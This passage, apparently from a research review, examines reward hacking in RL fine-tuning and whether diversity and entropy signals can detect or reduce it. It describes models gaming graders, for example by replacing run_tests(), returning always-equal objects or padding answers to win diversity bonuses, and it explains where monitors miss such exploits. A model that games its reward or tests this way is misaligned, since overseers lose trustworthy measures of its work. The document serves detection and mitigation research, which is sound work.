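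Neither the mean reward nor the reward variance distinguished the hacked stages from the earlier ones. Reward statistics also varied widely between prompts at step 300, when hacking was well established. Because each training step uses different prompts, this variation could hide a real change in the average. KL divergence spiked sharply, but all the rewards changed suddenly at the same time, so the spike could not show which reward the model was exploiting.

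This is evidence against using reward spread as a warning sign, at least when rewards are graded and the mix of prompts changes. It is weaker evidence about output diversity, because images can become nearly identical in content while small differences still give them different scores. A DreamSim curve for the same images would have measured their diversity directly.

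## How good an alarm diversity loss makes

A fall in diversity would make a poor alarm for reward hacking on its own, because diversity also falls in most runs that go well. It might still help when combined with other signals, or as an easily measured reason to inspect a run more closely. Whether it does depends on how often diversity falls in runs without reward hacking, which studies of diversity seldom report.

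### Scoring an alarm

An alarm's detection rate is the share of hacking runs in which it goes off before hacking starts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other runs in which it goes off at all. Its lead time has to be long enough for someone to act. The alarm also has to predict hacking better than the proxy reward curve alone, which every run records anyway.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested their detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. The detectors caught 81.7% of the reward hacking (recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were right (precision). Some of these detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which developers usually can't do during training.

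Precision depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 20% of runs hack, and a diversity alarm goes off in 90% of those and in 60% of the others. Out of 100 runs, it goes off in 18 of the 20 that hack and in 48 of the 80 that don't. Only 18 of the 66 alarms are right, or 27%. The general formula is

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of runs that hack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 90%, it gives these values:

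| False-alarm rate | 5% of runs hack | 20% of runs hack | 50% of runs hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 30% | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% | 90% |

In the example, the alarm gives so many false positives that it is more informative when it does not go off. An alarm raises the probability of hacking only from 20% to 27%, while the absence of one lowers it to 6%, since just 2 of the 34 runs without an alarm involve hacking.

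Experiments with planted exploits can make an alarm look much better than it is, because reward hacking is common in them. In CHERRL, the model hacked its reward in six of the eight runs with a biased judge. If the alarm in the example went off at the same rates in those runs, both with and without hacking, 82% of its alarms would be right.

The false-alarm rate also has to be measured over whole runs. If a healthy run has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each check, and the checks are independent, 63% of healthy runs will set off the alarm within 100 checks. Readings at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but a small error rate per check can still produce too many false alarms for the alarm to be useful. Lead time needs an upper limit too, because if any alarm before onset counts as a success, one that goes off at step 10 of every run has a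 perfect detection rate.

Tracking diversity may add little to what the reward curve already shows. With pass-or-fail rewards, the spread of rewards on a prompt depends only on its pass rate, so it adds nothing to a record of pass rates. Entropy added little more in Cui and colleagues' runs, where a curve with two constants related it to accuracy.

### False alarms in healthy runs

A low-entropy alarm would have gone off in all of Cui and colleagues' healthy runs. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) nevertheless treats entropy collapse as a practical indicator of broader training failure, on the grounds that an overly concentrated model makes further training brittle. Entropy collapse can be a useful sign of training failure even if it is a poor sign of reward hacking, because training can fail for reasons unrelated to hacking.

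Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, use an entropy alarm to detect a failure other than reward hacking. They gave coding models increasing amounts of supervised training before RL. The overtrained Qwen models started RL with low entropy and wrote nearly identical rollouts. By step 200 their pass rate was 2%, so about 85% of groups of eight rollouts contained only failures and gave no learning signal. Aphale and Liu recommend stopping a 400-step run at step 150 if entropy has more than halved since step 10. A developer who took this alarm as a sign of hacking would look for an exploit when the model had only stopped solving problems.

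*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests entropy as an alarm most directly. Its agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Besides a reward of 10 for success, they earned a small reward when their predictions of the next observation improved. When all rollouts in a group failed, their rewards differed only by these small rewards and penalties, which GRPO magnified to full strength by dividing by the standard deviation. The agents learned to repeat actions with predictable results and eventually solved no tasks. A collapsed agent's entropy over the places it visited was a tenth of a healthy agent's. The total reward also fell, because success was worth far more than prediction, so this was a training collapse driven by an exploit rather than reward hacking in the usual sense.

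Policy entropy fell before these collapses, but it also fell in three kinds of healthy run. It reached 0.095 in a run that was succeeding without dividing by the standard deviation, and 0.094 in one that normalised the two rewards separately. In a run that used prediction as an extra training task instead of a reward, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the run's biggest improvement, so stopping it then would have prevented the success rate from jumping from 28% to 59%.

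Wang therefore combined three conditions: entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang derived the thresholds from four collapsed runs. Among 14 other runs, the rule detected all three collapses of this type, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in the 11 healthy runs. Its precision was at least 75% in this sample, where about a fifth of the runs collapsed. Because the sample is very small, the 95% confidence intervals include a detection rate as low as 29% and a false-alarm rate as high as 41%.

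The two added conditions describe this exploit, in which the agent predicts perfectly and never finishes. They would not help detect a rigged run_tests(). They also missed a related failure in larger models, where the collapsed agents' episodes ended before the time limit. The rule's success is therefore weak evidence that diversity loss would work as a general alarm.

### Conditions that could reduce false alarms

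An alarm could count a fall in entropy only if it comes before the reward levels off, the case that Ghosh and colleagues call dangerous. This would exclude models whose outputs narrow after they master their task, but not models that lose entropy early, as Cui and colleagues' did. It would also have stopped the run whose entropy sank to 0.04 just before its breakthrough.

Low variety among high-scoring outputs is a more promising alarm condition, because it excludes entropy drops caused only by the model making fewer errors. A model that settles on one honest method for each problem would still set off the alarm, so outputs should also be compared across unrelated problems. This requires recognising the strategy behind each output, which takes more work than reading entropy from a log.

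A widening gap between the proxy reward and held-out checks is the strongest condition to combine with a diversity alarm, because it measures the failure directly, but the diversity measure may then add little. Suppose the gap reaches its threshold in 80% of hacking runs and 10% of other runs, while the diversity alarm fires in 90% and 60% of them, independently of the gap within each group. If 20% of runs hack, the gap alone has a precision of 67%. Requiring both signals raises precision to 75% but lowers the detection rate from 80% to 72%. A developer could probably get a similar trade-off by raising the gap threshold and ignoring diversity.

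### Early warning before abrupt transitions

Ecologists and climate scientists have a general theory of warning signs, which Scheffer and colleagues reviewed in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009). A lake or a climate in a stable state recovers from small disturbances. As it approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down. The simplest model is

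x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where x is the distance from the stable state and a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later. The correlation between successive values of x is a, and the variance of x is σ²/(1 − a²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². The warning signs are therefore rising autocorrelation and rising variance, whereas a diversity alarm waits for variation to shrink.

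Another difference is that the theory concerns how one quantity fluctuates over time, while reward spread and output diversity measure differences among rollouts from the same moment. The spread of rewards could shrink while the average reward fluctuated more and more from step to step. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a diversity alarm to work, though it does not rule one out.

It is also doubtful that hacking is a transition of this kind. In the simple selection model, an exploit that scores better than honest work starts to spread as soon as the policy samples it, so there is no stable honest state that gradually becomes unstable. Moya and colleagues' condition does allow for such a state, because changes in the policy could turn a shrinking share of hacks into a growing one. Fluctuations in that share should then last longer as the turning point approaches, but tracking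 them requires knowing which outputs are hacks.

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), a research report on a personal blog, applies the theory to the hacking rate. Its method removes the trend, computes the correlation between successive values in a sliding window, and gives a warning when the correlation exceeds 0.7. Chauhan reports warnings 700 to 2,800 steps ahead and no false alarms. However, hacking began in only 8 of the 20 combinations of reward scheme and difficulty level, and the recall figures imply that the method caught six of them. Seeing no false alarms in the other 12 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The method also requires measuring the hacking rate, which could then be monitored directly.

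Researchers often look for early warning signs in the records of systems that they already know collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings show how this can mislead them. They simulated systems that changed state purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they selected only the simulations that had changed state, the usual warning signs appeared more often than they should have. A chance collapse often begins with a run of disturbances in one direction, which in hindsight looks like a slow loss of stability.

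The same bias could affect work on reward hacking. The 50-step leads in *RAGEN*, for example, come from the finished curves of runs already known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the problem, and RL fine-tuning runs are much easier to replicate than lakes. Researchers could fix the alarm threshold in advance, repeat each configuration with several random seeds, and score the alarm on every run, including those in which nothing went wrong.

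### Probing for known exploits

Other methods test for the exploit more directly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measure what a model has learned about its scorer, a capability they call PRIME. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model against an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.

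At each checkpoint, the model answered three questions about each program in a fixed set, all of which passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. The questions were whether the program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used, if any. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

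The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before the hacking rate reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, though the score also rose first with nearby thresholds. A comparison of checkpoints with similar current behaviour is more convincing. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, those with high scores had a hacking rate of 37% after 20 more steps, against 5% for those with low scores. The score therefore adds information beyond the current hacking rate, which nobody seems to have shown for a diversity measure. The comparison uses 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller.

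PRIME can also give false alarms. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the true reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed above 0.7. Closing all three loopholes in another copy left the score equally high. An alarm based on the score would have kept going off for both copies. For the first copy, the alarm would have been partly justified, because when they restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

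The researchers also found directions in the model's activations that correspond to the three kinds of answer. These gave a signal four to seven steps earlier than the questions did. But they computed the directions from the step-200 checkpoint, after hacking had begun, so nobody could have used them as an alarm during that first run.

EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate how likely an exploit is before it becomes common enough to observe. Its method has four steps:

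1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on programs that use exploits, without any reasoning.
2. Let the copy write out reasoning before its answers, and keep the reasoning that leads to exploits.
3. Give the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and see how often it goes on to use an exploit.
4. Multiply each success by p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing that opening and q is the copy's.

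If the copy writes an opening with probability 1 in 100 and the original model writes it with probability 1 in 1,000,000, each exploit that results from that opening counts as 1/10,000 of an exploit. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. EleutherAI found a likely reason, which is that the openings were full of deliberate cheating, while the model mostly found exploits by accident. At the third checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits it produced without help came with no reasoning about exploits.

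The trend in the estimates was more useful. Using checkpoints up to about step 14, it ranked all six exploit types that later exceeded a 10% rate above all ten cases that did not, giving an AUC of 1. EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, whereas in a real run, hacking and honest outcomes would come from the same kind of training. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL.

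### Signals that need no list of exploits

CHERRL's detection agent reads training logs. It has access to the prompts, outputs, proxy scores and scoring rubrics, but not the clean reward or the planted bias. It compares early and late outputs, guesses at an exploit, measures how common the suspected behaviour is over time, and narrows down when the rise began. In six runs, its estimates of onset were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error was 82 steps, in a run where the plausible onsets spanned 142 steps.

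Wang, Hao and colleagues compared it with two simpler monitors, which judged three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Both monitors missed the same three runs, all on health questions, and giving one monitor the proxy score did not help. They probably missed these runs because they examined each step in isolation. An answer that ends by inviting further questions looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when thousands of answers start to end that way. This favors measures that compare outputs, as diversity measures do.

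The agent cost about 5 cents per run, and the simpler monitors about a third of a cent. The agent worked on complete logs, so it could use the late, obvious stage of an exploit to find the beginning. These results don't show whether it could give a warning during training. Hacking occurred in all six runs, so the false alarm rate is also unknown. CHERRL's runs without hacking would be an obvious next test.

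The Cluster Separation Index instead measures how far outputs have moved during RL in a reward model's internal representations. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced it together with a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to human preferences. The method groups current outputs by their representations in that reward model, then measures the distance from each group's centre to the nearest pre-RL output. The index rises when groups form far from any pre-RL output, which *InfoRM* found to accompany over-optimisation of the reward.

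This measures how far outputs have moved from earlier ones more than how diverse they are. It would be low if outputs had all become alike but stayed close to earlier ones, and high if they were varied but strange. It could therefore stay low during some harmless narrowing that would set off an entropy alarm. But it depends on the special reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a follow-up, found that outliers in a standard reward model's representations did not reliably indicate hacking.

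An internal signal that takes less computation is the size of the activations in the final layer of the model being trained. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe work that found this size drops sharply as hacking occurs, apparently because the model has stopped using the prompt and fallen back on a template. Tracking it adds little computation, but because the drop comes as hacking occurs, it may give no early warning.

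### What diversity measures offer in exchange

| Signal | True-reward checks? | Known exploits? | Other requirements | Evidence as an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward spread and token entropy | No | No | Rewards and token probabilities | Falls in many healthy runs |
| Strategy counts and embedding distance | No | No | An encoder or judge model | Seemingly untested against known onsets |
| PRIME questions | Yes, to choose the programs | Yes | Two judge models | About 40 steps of warning |
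| Importance sampling | Yes, to confirm exploits | Yes | Token probabilities and a fine-tuned copy | Perfect ranking of 16 easy cases, without RL |
| CHERRL's log reader | No | No | Complete logs and a capable agent | Average error of 20 steps, after the fact |
| Cluster Separation Index | No | No | Internals of a special reward model | Rises with over-optimisation |

The main advantage of reward spread and token entropy is that they take almost no extra effort to monitor. Training libraries commonly log both at every step, and practitioners such as Verma already use them to diagnose failing runs. Using them also doesn't require guessing the exploit in advance. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that KL divergence adds up all changes in a model's outputs regardless of their direction, and reward spread and token entropy share this weakness.

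Diversity loss is easy to measure, so it could be used to choose which runs get a more thorough check. In the 100-run example, reviewing only the runs that set off the alarm would reduce the number of reviews from 100 to 66 but miss 2 of the 20 hacking runs. That saving is modest if experts have to read the outputs, and hardly worth the missed cases if an agent can read a log for 5 cents. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 60%, only 26 runs would need review, and the same two hacking runs would be missed.

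## Restoring diversity and whether it reduces hacking

Restoring diversity can hold back an exploit that has become common, but it can also help a rare exploit spread. Many methods that restore diversity have made images more varied or improved a model's chance of solving a problem in several attempts, but few studies have checked whether they reduce reward hacking. The best direct evidence comes from an image generator, where a diversity term improved several quality scores not used in training, although a selective KL penalty helped more.

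### Fitness sharing

Niching methods keep several distinct kinds of solution alive in one population. The best known is fitness sharing, which Goldberg and Richardson put into its usual form in 1987. It divides each solution's fitness by a count of its neighbours:

shared fitness = fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ)

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d < σ, and 0 otherwise

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two solutions, σ is the niche radius, and α, usually 1, sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. The sum includes the solution itself, which counts as 1, so a solution with no neighbours keeps its full fitness and each of five identical solutions gets a fifth of its fitness.

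Two hypothetical groups of eight rollouts show how this affects an exploit. The first group has five identical exploits that each score 1 and three distinct honest answers that each score 0.8. The second has one exploit that scores 1 and seven nearly identical honest answers that each score 0.8.

| Group | Answers | Score | Shared score | GRPO advantage without sharing | GRPO advantage with sharing |
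|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 exploits | 1 | 0.2 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| First | 3 honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.29 | +1.29 |
| Second | 1 exploit | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Second | 7 honest | 0.8 | 0.11 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

In the first group, sharing reverses the update so that it favours honesty. In the second, sharing would make the exploit spread faster under a genetic algorithm, raising its expected number of offspring from 1.2 to 4.4. Sharing would not speed up the exploit under standard GRPO, because when a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. In versions of GRPO that skip this division, sharing would raise the exploit's advantage from 0.175 to 0.775.

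Even with standard GRPO, sharing can establish an exploit that ordinary training would eliminate, if the exploit scores slightly less than honest work. An exploit that scored 0.7 in the second group would normally get an advantage of −2.65. With sharing, it would get +2.65, because 0.7 is far above 0.11.

Fitness sharing can limit an exploit's spread, but it does not remove the exploit. In a genetic algorithm with sharing, the population settles when every niche has the same shared fitness, which happens when the number of solutions in each niche is proportional to its fitness. If one exploit has a fitness of 1 and three honest strategies each have a fitness of 0.8, the exploit settles at 29% of the population instead of taking over. If the exploit came in five forms that looked different enough to count as separate niches, together they would settle at 68%.

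### Choosing a distance and a radius

Exploits that look different escape the penalty, so a lot depends on how an algorithm measures distance. Suppose the five exploits in the first group differ in wording. An encoder places them 0.1 apart, and places any two answers with different strategies 0.4 apart. With α = 1, the shared scores depend on the radius as follows:

| Niche radius σ | Each exploit | Each honest answer |
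|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Every exploit counts as unique if the radius is very small. If it is very large, all answers count as neighbours, and the exploits' higher raw score again decides the outcome.

Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, call the choice of radius the method's major flaw. Choosing it requires knowing how far apart the good solutions are, which people rarely know in advance, and the method assumes they are all about equally far apart. Skvorc, van Stein and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties*, instead reset the radius in each generation to the average distance between solutions. In the group above, that would give a radius of 0.29, which works. It would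 not help if the encoder placed reworded exploits as far apart as different strategies.

Crowding is another niching method and needs no radius. In Kenneth De Jong's original version, each new solution replaces the most similar member of a small random sample of the population. Sareni and Krähenbühl note that this method often replaces the wrong solution, because the sample may contain nothing similar. In deterministic crowding, a later version, each child competes with the more similar of its two parents and replaces it only if the child is fitter. An exploit could then displace similar solutions but could not easily displace honest ones that look quite different.

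Crowding relies on solutions that persist until others replace them. GRPO discards its rollouts after each update, so crowding would have no solutions to preserve. Fitness sharing is easier to adapt to GRPO because it changes only the scores.

### Why GRPO cancels part of a diversity bonus

Many RL methods give a rollout a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO weakens such bonuses. With two rollouts per prompt, each is equally far from the other, so both get the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

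In larger groups, a bonus based on average distance keeps this fraction of its intended weight:

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

where K is the group size. The fraction is one third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. An unusual answer also raises the bonuses of the other answers in its group, but GRPO rewards each answer for beating the others and so counts this benefit against it.

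Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with K times the change it makes to the group's average reward. They tested it on survey questions, using two samples per question and a reward for matching the spread of people's answers. GRPO converged on the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

This is strong evidence about diversity but not about hacking. After allowing for a constant factor, Team-GRPO roughly doubles the penalty on repeated answers in the two groups above with shared scores. Those answers are exploits in the first group but honest in the second.

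### Weighting answers by rarity

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, avoid this cancellation by changing the advantage after GRPO has subtracted the mean. A larger language model sorts the rollouts for a problem by strategy, ignoring differences in wording, and the method divides each rollout's advantage by a power of its cluster's size:

weighted advantage = A / f^α

where f is the number of rollouts in the cluster and α is between 0 and 1.

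Suppose four exploits that share a strategy and one honest solution pass a test, and three other programs fail. GRPO would give each passing program an advantage of +0.77. With α = 1, the weighting leaves the honest solution at +0.77 and lowers each exploit to +0.19, so the four exploits together get the same total advantage as the honest solution. If four honest solutions shared a strategy and the exploit were alone, the exploit would get the larger advantage.

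Unlike fitness sharing, this method never changes the sign of an advantage. In the first group of eight, each exploit would still get +0.15 and each honest answer −1.29. The weights have no effect in a zero-variance group.

Hu, Wang and colleagues evaluated this method with pass@k. On AIME competition problems, GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k, averaged over values of k up to 64, from 0.131 to 0.116, while their method raised it to 0.160. They scored final answers against known correct ones and did not study exploits.

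Related methods identify rare answers with less computation. Hao and colleagues describe *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) as giving more weight to correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce and less to likely ones. This requires no judge, but it could also give more weight to a newly discovered exploit, which is an unlikely answer that passes. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports that its method, Cue-GRPO, added about 6% to the time per training step, against 62% for the uniqueness-aware alternative it tested. Cue-GRPO found an average of only 2.25 clusters per group on mathematics problems, so there may often be few rare strategies to favour.

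A diversity bonus can also restore a learning signal in zero-variance groups. *DSDR* (2026) gives the bonus to correct answers, so their advantages differ even when every rollout passes. But if all of those rollouts were exploits, the bonus would reinforce the most unusual ones. The model would then learn more ways to cheat, and strategy counts would rise.

### When the model exploits the diversity bonus

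A diversity bonus is itself a proxy reward, and a model can exploit it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw this happen when they trained a mathematics model with a method called DIVER, described in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. One version of DIVER's bonus measures how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the other answers in its group. Another measures the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the other answers.

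When Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave the diversity bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. The model learned to write long answers because they received larger bonuses. On a hard problem, writing something unusual is also easier than finding the right answer. A length penalty stopped answers from growing longer, but accuracy remained poor.

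They fixed this mainly by giving the bonus only to correct answers. They also capped the bonus and reduced its weight as training progressed. With these changes and both kinds of bonus, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.1% on mathematics benchmarks and 58.8% on other subjects, compared with 40.7% and 55.2% for GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

This is direct evidence that a diversity bonus can cause hacking and that restricting the bonus can prevent that particular exploit. It isn't evidence that diversity reduces hacking of the main reward, which compared answers with known solutions. In Deng and colleagues' coding environment, a bonus for "correct" programs would also go to programs that replaced run_tests(), because the checker accepts them.

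Hu, Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But the total bonus for a finished answer is its discounted diversity score, so the modified reward is still higher for the more unusual of two correct answers. Restricting the bonus to correct answers seems to have been the more important safeguard.

### Diversity bonuses for images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, sort the images for each prompt into clusters using DreamSim distances, then add a bonus to each image's quality score:

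bonus = √(N / n)

where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in the image's cluster. If 24 images form clusters of 20 and 4, the bonuses are 1.10 and 2.45. The square root makes the difference smaller than under fitness sharing. Since the method adds the bonus instead of multiplying by it, a poor image also benefits from being rare.

They also changed how strongly training holds the generator to the original model at each denoising step. In their measurements, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in these steps because the added noise is greatest, so they replaced it with a constraint that starts strong and weakens in later steps.

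Together, the two changes raised semantic diversity by 13 to 18% at matched quality scores. Matching the scores makes the comparison fairer than comparing finished models with different rewards. The result supports the claim that generators can keep more variety without scoring worse, but a scorer that doesn't penalize distorted hands wouldn't penalize them in more varied images either.

### What GARDO shows about hacking

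*GARDO*, by He, Ye and colleagues, combines a diversity term with two changes to the KL penalty, and its ablations separate their effects. The diversity term multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. In the first group of eight above, identical exploits would get an advantage of zero, but the honest answers would keep their negative advantages.

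The gated KL penalty applies only to images whose training reward looks suspicious. The method measures the share of the batch that an image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers. The difference is the image's uncertainty, so an image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but an average of 45% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.50. He, Ye and colleagues report that penalising the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty was enough to prevent hacking. The method also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so that the penalty does not keep pulling the generator back to its starting point.

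Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained for 2,000 steps on GenEval and for 600 steps on the accuracy of text in its images. HPSv3 is a later version of the HPS preference scorer.

| Training reward | Method | Result on that reward | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | GenEval 0.63, text 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
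| GenEval | GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text accuracy | GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text accuracy | GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
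| Text accuracy | Full GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

On GenEval, adding the diversity term to GARDO left the training reward at 0.95 and raised all three outside scores. Plain GRPO scored 2.97 points lower on HPSv3 than the original model. GARDO without the diversity term recovered 1.88 of those points, and adding the term recovered another 0.66. On text accuracy, the term raised HPSv3 by 0.53 but left PickScore and CLIPScore unchanged.

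This is the best support for the correction claim, because the proxy reward stayed about the same while independent quality measures improved. The study also reports gains on an aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, but the gate uses both scorers to find suspicious images, so they are not fully independent. The table gives one value per method, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that an earlier version of HPS was poor at detecting visible defects.

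Part of the benefit could come from weaker reinforcement of high-scoring images rather than from greater variety. If the diversity scores in the table are cosine distances multiplied by 100, typical distances are around 0.2. Multiplying positive advantages by these distances would greatly weaken positive updates while leaving negative ones at full strength. A control that multiplied all positive advantages by the same average factor would separate the two explanations.

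Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a smaller change, also helped, raising HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval. An ordinary KL penalty protected quality much better, but the training reward reached only 0.81 in the same number of steps. In Flow-GRPO's longer runs, penalised models nearly caught up with unpenalised ones.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus directly rewards uncertainty in the policy. Most of the evidence concerns its effect on accuracy, and it is mixed. *TRE* (2026) found that a mild bonus helped with short answers but did harm as the length limit grew. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compared an entropy bonus with a novelty bonus in small-scale mathematics runs. Both reached a pass@32 of 28.0%, but the entropy-bonus run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty-bonus run was stable through step 20.

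*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is one of the few direct tests on hacking. It trained agents in versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid-based games designed to expose unsafe behaviour. An instruction to explore delayed the agents' convergence on exploitative strategies but did not prevent it. Entropy bonuses did not solve the problem either, because the range between a weight too small to have an effect and one large enough to destabilise training was narrow. The study suggests that agents needed to follow a different course of action for many steps, which random variation in individual tokens does not encourage.

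A calculation shows why the useful range of entropy weights may be narrow. If training maximises reward plus τ times the entropy over whole outputs, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its average reward. Suppose a model can produce one exploit that always scores 1, sixteen honest attempts that average 0.2, and 1,000 nonsense outputs that score 0.

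| Entropy weight τ | Exploit | Honest attempts | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 4% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2% | 97% |

Raising the entropy bonus's weight suppresses the exploit, but the model then produces nonsense instead of honest work. Real training starts from a model that rarely writes nonsense, and it does not reach this optimum, so the figures overstate the problem. Still, an entropy bonus cannot favour honest variety. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off and recommends targeting the bonus at particular tokens.

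Targeting tokens the model is uncertain about can also speed up entropy collapse. Hao and colleagues found that two methods that give these tokens larger advantages had this effect once entropy had begun to fall, because updates to uncertain tokens change entropy more, whether up or down.

### Higher clipping limits

DAPO's higher upper clipping limit lets training reinforce rare tokens more strongly. This preserves entropy, but it could also help a rare exploit spread faster. If every update multiplied the probability of an exploit's key token by the limit, the token would go from 0.1% to above 50% in 35 updates with a limit of 1.2 and in 26 with a limit of 1.28. These figures only show the direction of the effect, because the limit does not strictly bound each change.

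The published results again concern diversity and accuracy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found in their comparison that the higher limit preserved variety in wording and formulas, but entropy rose to a problematic level later in training. They did not test whether the higher limit made hacking more or less likely.

### KL penalties and flat regions

There is more evidence that KL penalties reduce hacking, including Flow-GRPO's image results. However, a KL penalty both preserves variety and keeps the model away from unfamiliar outputs where the scorer is unreliable, so either effect could explain the drop in hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* argues that constraints on token probabilities, such as KL penalties, can reduce hacking effectively but restrict the policy too much, which limits how far it can improve.

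*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces hacking without adding a diversity term. The method penalises large gradients, which steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely change its reward. The paper derives a link between flatness and the accuracy of a reward model, and finds that gradient size and reward accuracy are correlated in practice.

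In experiments, gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty and kept models from focusing too much on answer format in mathematics and from hacking an AI judge. The researchers also found that resetting the reference model, as GARDO does, leads to flatter regions where the reward is more accurate. This offers another explanation for part of GARDO's success and shows that increasing diversity is not the only way to reduce hacking.

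### Rolling back when entropy falls and reward stalls

Some interventions respond to a warning sign instead of acting throughout training. RAGEN's filter for prompts with low reward spread is one example. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, go further and return to an earlier checkpoint. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Their rule compares moving averages of entropy H and of the judge's score a over the last w updates:

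H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the procedure is as follows:

1. Restore the model and the optimiser from the last checkpoint before the collapse.
2. Raise the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005.
3. Lower the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.
4. Resume training until the reward reaches a new plateau.

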